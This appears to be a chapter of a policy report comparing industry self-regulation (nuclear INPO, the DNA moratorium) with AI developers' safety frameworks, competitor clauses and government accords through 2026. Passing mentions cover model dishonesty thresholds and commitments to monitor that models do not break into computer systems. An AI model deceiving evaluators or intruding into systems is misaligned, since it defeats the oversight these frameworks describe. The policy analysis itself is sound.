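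Joseph Rees based his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), on well over a hundred interviews. Officials told him that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the companies saw that the public and the government would blame all of them for the next failure at any one of them, so even a company with an excellent plant had a strong reason to care about the worst plant in the country.

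The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks reviewing its findings. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. These engineers knew where to look for problems, and those on loan took what they learned back to their own plants.

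INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president met the chief executives of all 26 reactor companies in private and read out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it immediately, and a 5 led to a shutdown. The other executives might offer to lend staff to the struggling company. Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure, but its members discussed assessments they had written themselves.

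The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to plants with better INPO grades. It also required members to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight, and no company had ever tried to leave. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, made reactor owners share some of the cost of a major accident at any plant. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that this made the companies insurers of one another.

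The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator, could also close a plant. King and Lenox recall that Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its grades confidential, but it met the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular plants.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and made more visits, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years before the NRC stepped in, but the NRC acted on concerns that INPO had raised, so the two bodies depended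 on each other.

The industry's safety record improved greatly over the next decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns and much lower worker exposure to radiation. INPO's contribution is harder to establish, because all the reactor companies joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker in design than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, although Rees's account of how INPO worked is convincing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

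Most reactor companies sold electricity in separate territories at state-regulated prices, so a company that lent an engineer to a struggling plant was not helping a rival take its customers. Few other industries share this advantage. The National Commission expected oil companies to find it harder to help each other, because their drilling methods were trade secrets.

### A pause that biologists kept

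In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning work with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague warned that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure the work was safe, so he postponed putting the DNA into bacteria.

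Other laboratories moved ahead quickly, and in April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists to discuss the risks. On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* published their letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the suspension covered only work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

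Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) both say the moratorium was "universally observed". No inspectors visited laboratories, so the claim rests on the absence of known breaches. It is still plausible, because biologists gained little from experiments they couldn't publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach. A company that secretly trains an AI model, however, can use or sell it without explaining how it was made.

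The scientists had several other reasons to comply. The halt was narrow and had a natural end, since the letter also called for an international conference to assess the dangers. The people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding. If scientists did nothing, politicians might impose rules, and several legislators proposed laws during the 1970s.

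The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, seven months after the letter. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. A majority agreed, over some loud objections, to let most of the research resume under strict precautions. An NIH committee turned this agreement into detailed guidelines, which the agency released in June 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment with a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. They also matched each type with strains of bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

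The process took about 23 months, from the letter to the guidelines. These were a condition of government funding and not a law, because none of the proposed bills passed. They therefore did not bind companies that paid for their own research, which mattered little in 1974 but more as the technique became profitable. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, set up to exploit it, followed in 1976.

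Scientists relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that the dangers were small. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes in biology, partly because economic self-interest now played a larger role in them. He also thought it had helped that scientists settled the matter before opposing camps had formed, whereas such camps already exist in the debate over AI.

### Conditions for success

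| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | DNA moratorium | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 130 to 160 firms, with many more outside | All reactor owners, 26 by 2011 | A small research field | A handful of leading firms, some in China |
| Inspection | Self-assessment only | Every two years, by experts from the industry | None, but researchers wanted to publish | Recent pledges to admit outsiders |
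| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Bad grades, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Disapproval, later loss of funding | Mostly bad publicity |
| Threat of regulation | Not tied to the codes | A regulator that could close plants | Bills in Congress and elsewhere | Unpredictable |
| Harm shared by all | Reputation | Reputation and accident costs | Reputation and freedom to do research | Partly shared reputation |

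INPO met all five conditions, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered most. Some failures help to narrow this down. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let a few global investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. A collapse at one bank could ruin the others, but nobody adequately checked their assessments. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Evidently, a voluntary programme can fail even when its members are few and share a danger.

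The threat of regulation can also disappear once an industry makes a promise. American electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The regulator had made a concession in return for a promise it did not enforce. It might have done better to postpone its rule on condition that the companies let inspectors in.

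The biologists succeeded without inspection, but they had to hold off on only a few experiments for a few months. Outside checks and a credible threat of regulation seem to matter most for restraint that is meant to last. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* adds that most firms' willingness to comply may depend on someone forcing the minority of free-riders to comply too.

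AI developers come closest to meeting the first condition because there are so few of them, though they don't all belong to the same bodies. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported in July 2026 that xAI was the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group. That month Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American, industry-funded body to test models before release, voluntarily at first. He did not explain how it would compel Chinese developers to take part. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, while the head of Cohere, a smaller company, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel".

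Inspection by peers would be harder for AI developers than for nuclear companies. The *Los Angeles Times* article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), predicts that few developers will want to lend out their best engineers or risk losing trade secrets. It proposes that a permanent, well-paid staff do the inspections instead. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, but it also relied on borrowed engineers for much of its expertise.

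AI developers have no equivalent of INPO's link between grades and insurance, though they may face some legal risk if they break public promises. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes an argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish firms that break the voluntary commitments they made at the White House. That would penalise a firm for misleading the public, but not for refusing to sign.

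Washington's threat to regulate is hard to judge. The Los Angeles Times article argues that the government can no longer intervene credibly, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes. But TechCentral reported that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model showed Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. If the government can act but may do so for any reason, or not at all, developers have less incentive to keep a particular promise than reactor owners had under the NRC.

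AI developers also share harm less fully than reactor owners did. A disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them, which is why Live Science calls them hostages of one another. But after a smaller accident, a rival could gain the developer's customers. Reactor designs change slowly enough for an inspection every 24 months to be useful, whereas an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

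## How safety frameworks spread and were loosened

Each leading AI developer writes its own safety framework, a published policy that ties the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they require. AI developers have no common rulebook like the chemical industry's codes. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea for these frameworks came from METR itself, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and two rivals had their own within eight months. By mid-2026 all three had weakened their promises to pause.

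### What one threshold requires

The version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 to February 2026 included a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

Anthropic promised to test its models for that ability. It would apply a package of safeguards called ASL-3 unless it could make a good case that a model fell well short. The package included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If the package wasn't ready, Anthropic would use stopgaps of equal strength. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train another model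 as capable until its security was good enough.

That last step matters most for reciprocity, because it is the one that could let a rival get ahead.

Anthropic (2026) later admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. A rival trying to judge whether Anthropic had kept its promise would have faced the same uncertainty with less information.

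### Adoption before and after a government deadline

The table counts days from Anthropic's first policy. Because a framework is a set of promises, the table mostly shows how quickly others followed with pledges of their own.

| Date | Developer | Step | Days | Government deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, first version | 90 | Before |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first version | 241 | Before |
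| 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, including Zhipu of China | Promise at Seoul to publish frameworks | 245 | Sets a deadline of February 2025 |
| 24 December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Joint industry commitments | 462 | Separate from Seoul |
| Early February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) | Frameworks | About 500 to 510 | At the deadline |
| By March 2025 | Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Nvidia | Frameworks | At most 559 | After the Seoul promise |
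| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Framework | 651 to 681 | None |
| Still none on 3 June 2026 | Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | | Unmatched after 988 | Missed by Zhipu and Mistral |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Three of the 16 already had frameworks, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded.

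OpenAI and Google DeepMind are therefore the only clear candidates for voluntary matching, and even they acted under some government pressure. Both, like Anthropic, had signed commitments at the White House in July 2023. Britain then asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI promised a framework on 26 October, 37 days after Anthropic published its own and six days before the summit. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul summit and the second version six days before the Paris summit. Google DeepMind (2025) linked the second version to the Seoul commitments.

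Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks within about a week of one another as the deadline arrived, about 500 days after Anthropic published its own. They appear to have been responding much more to the deadline than to Anthropic's example. xAI published only a draft at that point and released the final version in August.

The spread of frameworks then stalled. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with frameworks, and so did the December edition. By then 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for missing the deadline.

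Chinese developers made a different kind of promise in December 2024, when 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed industry commitments to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open. They did not each have to name a capability at which they would stop. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in 2025 with a framework that had explicit red lines, but it isn't a commercial rival of Anthropic in the way that DeepSeek is. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought the three Chinese companies they rated largely deferred to their government on safety. If so, it is probably wrong to expect them to match a concession by an American company.

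### Similar headings, different contents

All twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison include safeguards on release, some form of oversight and a procedure for changing the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer include the elements that could make a developer lose its lead. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

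Rivals sometimes copied the substance of Anthropic's framework closely. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's threshold for weapons refers to people with a basic technical background, and one of Microsoft's refers to people with a scientific or technical education. xAI instead set numerical thresholds. It would release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. Most frameworks lack such clear numbers, but the first threshold measures how often the model refuses, and the danger also depends on what the model could teach someone who got past the refusals.

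Independent ratings suggest that even the better frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would reach 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. Earning the remaining points would require going beyond anything the twelve do now.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. These companies adopted frameworks in roughly that order. But early adopters may have cared more about safety, so the grades don't show that late adopters copied carelessly.

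### Testing the race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long hoped that good practice would spread through competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest account of how this "race to the top" works in recruiting. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that the process works better for a company in the lead.

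The mechanism is plausible because few people can do this work, and a company notices when it loses one, whereas it may never learn why a customer went elsewhere. In the models, each lost candidate lowers T, the payoff for racing while a rival holds back.

But Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, because it helps justify Anthropic's decision to build powerful AI at all. He doesn't name the practices, companies or dates, and he mentions no practice that rivals ignored. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that an applicant who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite one of its practices whether or not it mattered, which could give other companies a false idea of its importance. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to do both.

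Documents give better evidence that companies borrow from each other's frameworks, and not only from Anthropic's. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic introduced two kinds of internal report, one on what a model can do and one on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published six months later, adopts both. It acknowledges the parallel with Anthropic's policy in one footnote, and in another it credits Meta's framework with informing OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks.

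There is also some evidence that companies matched each other's conduct. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in biology on 17 July, 56 days later. Anthropic counts other companies' biological-weapons classifiers as a success for its policy. But OpenAI might well have acted then without Anthropic's example, because the two companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time and OpenAI's framework already required such safeguards.

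When Anthropic announced its 2026 policy, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but it understates the time Google DeepMind took, which was almost eight.

Anthropic also thinks the principles behind these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This influence on law may be their largest effect. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so publishing one there is no longer a concession. Some companies now keep separate documents for their legal and voluntary commitments. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the three categories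 its Preparedness Framework tracks. A developer with two documents can loosen the voluntary one more easily, because the other covers its legal obligations.

### How the promises came to depend on rivals

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its rules because of what rivals do. Anthropic had an early, narrow one in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. Anthropic promised in the policy to have safeguards in place before a model crossed a threshold, but the footnote allowed it to lower them if another developer crossed the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

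Google DeepMind (2025) was vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, from 4 February 2025, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 that September. It allowed Google DeepMind to accept a model's security as adequate if, for example, that security matched or exceeded that of other models with similar capabilities or risks, even if those models were poorly secured.

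OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The Decoder included the condition about overall risk. Both descriptions are accurate, but Fortune's alone makes the clause seem much looser than it is.

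Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, recall that the old policy included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 divides the policy into what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the second part alone. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an appendix on competitors describes three situations:

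- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can.
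- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

If one rival is a month behind and has weak safeguards, neither duty to delay applies, although the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in this case. The second duty is also fragile because it depends on every relevant competitor, and each additional one makes it harder to be sure of them all.

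### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. According to Firstpost, the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

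Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Uncertainty about thresholds had weakened its public case for action. It expected to need protection later against the most capable state hackers, but this was not currently possible, according to a study by RAND, a research organisation, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose and preferred to change the promise openly before it had to be kept.

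Critics replied that a promise a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome was never worth much. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

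The critics have the stronger case on timing, because Anthropic gave up its promise when it expected rivals to race, before any of them had forced the choice. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, in which a pause would hand the lead to careless developers, "has not yet arisen". A tit-for-tat player waits for the other side to defect. Version 3.0 also fits poorly with the promise made at Seoul, although Anthropic can reply that it set its own thresholds and was free to change them.

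In return for a weaker promise, Anthropic now gives outsiders more information about the risks of its models. It promises to publish a report on those risks every three to six months, with some redactions. In certain circumstances outside experts will review the report and publish their comments, though those circumstances did not yet apply to Anthropic's models in February. As under the old policy, a third party will check about once a year whether Anthropic follows its own procedures.

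The policies kept changing during 2026:

- **Anthropic.** METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of its policy. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors. In November Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. The weaker promise did not prevent it from delaying some training that summer.
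- **Google DeepMind.** Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it raised the security standard for misuse risks but still relied on the company's internal judgement.
- **OpenAI.** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised on 18 August to "evolve" its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, still under the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out its current practice from training to release, but no replacement framework seems to have appeared by early December.

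### When a condition becomes an excuse

A competitor clause isn't necessarily a retreat, because conditional strategies such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat can sustain restraint. A developer that promises restraint whatever happens gives its rivals less reason to match it. But a clause written to discourage rivals from racing can look almost the same as one written to let the developer race.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
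|---|---|---|---|
| In case of doubt | Keeps its safeguards | Unclear | Has no duty to delay |
| Evidence needed | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has gone ahead | None specified | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all rivals are safe |
| Limit on loosening | Must stay safer than the rival | Security may fall to that of similar models | Keeps to its own company plan |
| Public notice | Required | None in the clause | Regular risk reports |
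| Who decides | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |

The first row may matter most, because developers are usually in doubt about how well their rivals protect unreleased models. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it has evidence against a rival, whereas Anthropic has to delay only once it has evidence of its own lead or of everyone else's good conduct.

It also matters how far a firm may loosen its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with Alder and Birch at 8 and a third firm at 2. If Alder and Birch may match the weakest firm, both can fall to 2. If each must stay at least one step safer than the firm it cites, neither can fall below 3. Even OpenAI's rule would therefore permit a steep drop without its condition about overall risk. That condition is easy to interpret loosely, because once one dangerous model is on the market, each further developer can argue that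 its own model adds little risk.

The way a framework defines a risk can weaken its commitments as rivals advance. Meta's 2025 framework required it to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Once a rival's model can enable the same attack, Meta's no longer does so uniquely, and the duty to stop may disappear without anyone invoking an exception. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases don't affect it.

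No developer in the table lets an outsider decide whether the condition has been met, and none promises to restore its safeguards by a set deadline once the rival improves. A stronger clause for Alder might allow it to lower one named safeguard only after an independent assessor confirms that Birch has released a comparable model without that safeguard. Alder would give 30 days' notice, stay safer than Birch, and restore the safeguard within 60 days of Birch adopting it. Birch would then know what it would lose by racing and how to get Alder to restore the safeguard.

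On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds instead. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that one aim was to keep careful companies from losing out commercially. Shared thresholds would reduce the need for competitor clauses, provided someone other than the developers judged the proof.

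## Promises to governments and what governments gave in return

Governments are the obvious outside judges for shared thresholds like OpenAI's, and they can offer developers lighter supervision in return for cooperation.

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, described how such an exchange could work in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator begins with persuasion. If a firm abuses that trust, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally the loss of its licence. If the firm cooperates again, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom.

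Ayres and Braithwaite's strategy resembles tit-for-tat and is partly based on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who had modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A firm can exploit a lenient regulator by evading the rules, and a regulator can exploit an open firm by punishing every small fault it admits. Both save time and money if neither exploits the other. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that many managers obey rules because they believe they should, and that a regulator who treats them as criminals from the start may destroy this goodwill.

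Whether a regulator can persuade a reluctant firm depends on what it could do if the firm refused. Suppose Alder would save $100 million by skipping an audit it had promised, but would pay $300 million if the regulator escalated. Alder gains by keeping its promise only if it thinks the chance of escalation is above one in three. It will never think that if the regulator can only write letters. It may not think so even if the regulator can close the company, if that is the only penalty available, because few people would expect a closure over a missed audit.

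### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

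The companies got public credit and had to give up little they could measure. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The government had not promised to delay regulation, and 101 days after the companies made the commitments, President Biden issued an executive order that went further. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the commitments alone.

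Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had visibly done by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

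The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13.3 per cent). The table shows some of the weakest results.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34.4%, with 8 companies at zero |
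| Sharing non-public information with the government | Met by 2 of 16 |
| Testing for every risk named in the commitments | Met by 2 of 16 |
| Giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority | Met by 2 of 16 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | Met by none |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower one is more likely to be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be above 21 per cent.

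A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero for it. This matters most for security, because a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief. It also matters for information given to the government, which officials would know about even if the public didn't. The average therefore measures publicly visible compliance, and actual compliance may have been higher.

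The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models that needed labels.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than those that signed in September, but this may reflect being large developers with staff to write safety documents more than being sincere. Six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Inflection, the only one that didn't, scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average.

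The companies had given their own account a year after signing, in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Inflection declined to comment, and the other six said that both employees and outsiders tested their models for dangerous flaws. Anthropic added that British government experts had tested its latest model before release. The magazine found progress on testing and watermarks, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the answers and later worked on the scoring study, said it was unclear whether the companies would have done the same without the commitments. The answers and scores can't settle that, because nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed.

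### Europe's code of practice

Developers made voluntary promises about how they would comply with the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. The promises are in a code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to explain how to meet those duties. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all such companies. A third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most capable models, who agree to keep a safety framework, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents within days.

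Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

In return, the Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more certainty that they were within the law. For a year, if a signatory hadn't carried out every measure straight away, the Commission would treat it as acting in good faith and help it to comply. Companies that didn't sign could expect more requests for information. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up convenience and goodwill but still has to obey the Act.

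The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, order a company to change or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding information, and must consider the company's promises under the code when it sets a fine. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, which has cooperation at the bottom and several levels of penalty above it.

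It is harder to tell how the Commission has used these powers since August, because it can begin a dialogue or ask for documents without announcing it. A lack of public cases could mean that companies are complying, that officials are questioning them privately, or that little is happening. A better test will come when Meta and a signatory have the same shortcoming. If the Commission treats them alike, companies will learn that signing brings few benefits.

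### Testing agreements and a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration first tried to get access to new models before their release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test theirs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had updated similar agreements from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering a system for approving models before release. The companies may have been volunteering for testing that they expected the government to demand soon.

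In June the government used much stronger powers, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that effectively took both models off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before making them available again, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government began near the top of the pyramid and moved down as the company cooperated. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them early access to a cybersecurity model. Both companies already had testing agreements, so they might have done this without Anthropic's example, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models must have made refusal look riskier.

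The administration also developed a framework for evaluating models and reviewed it with the leading developers on 4 August, but did not publish it. One critic quoted by Fortune objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were also unhappy. The large companies had given the government access and in return had at least learned what it wanted, but small developers can't trade on the same terms without knowing them.

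### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

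The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which fits on one page. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't break into computer systems.
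2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the agreement does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. The four layers also leave the auditor's findings inside the company, since the auditor reports to the board and nobody has to publish anything.

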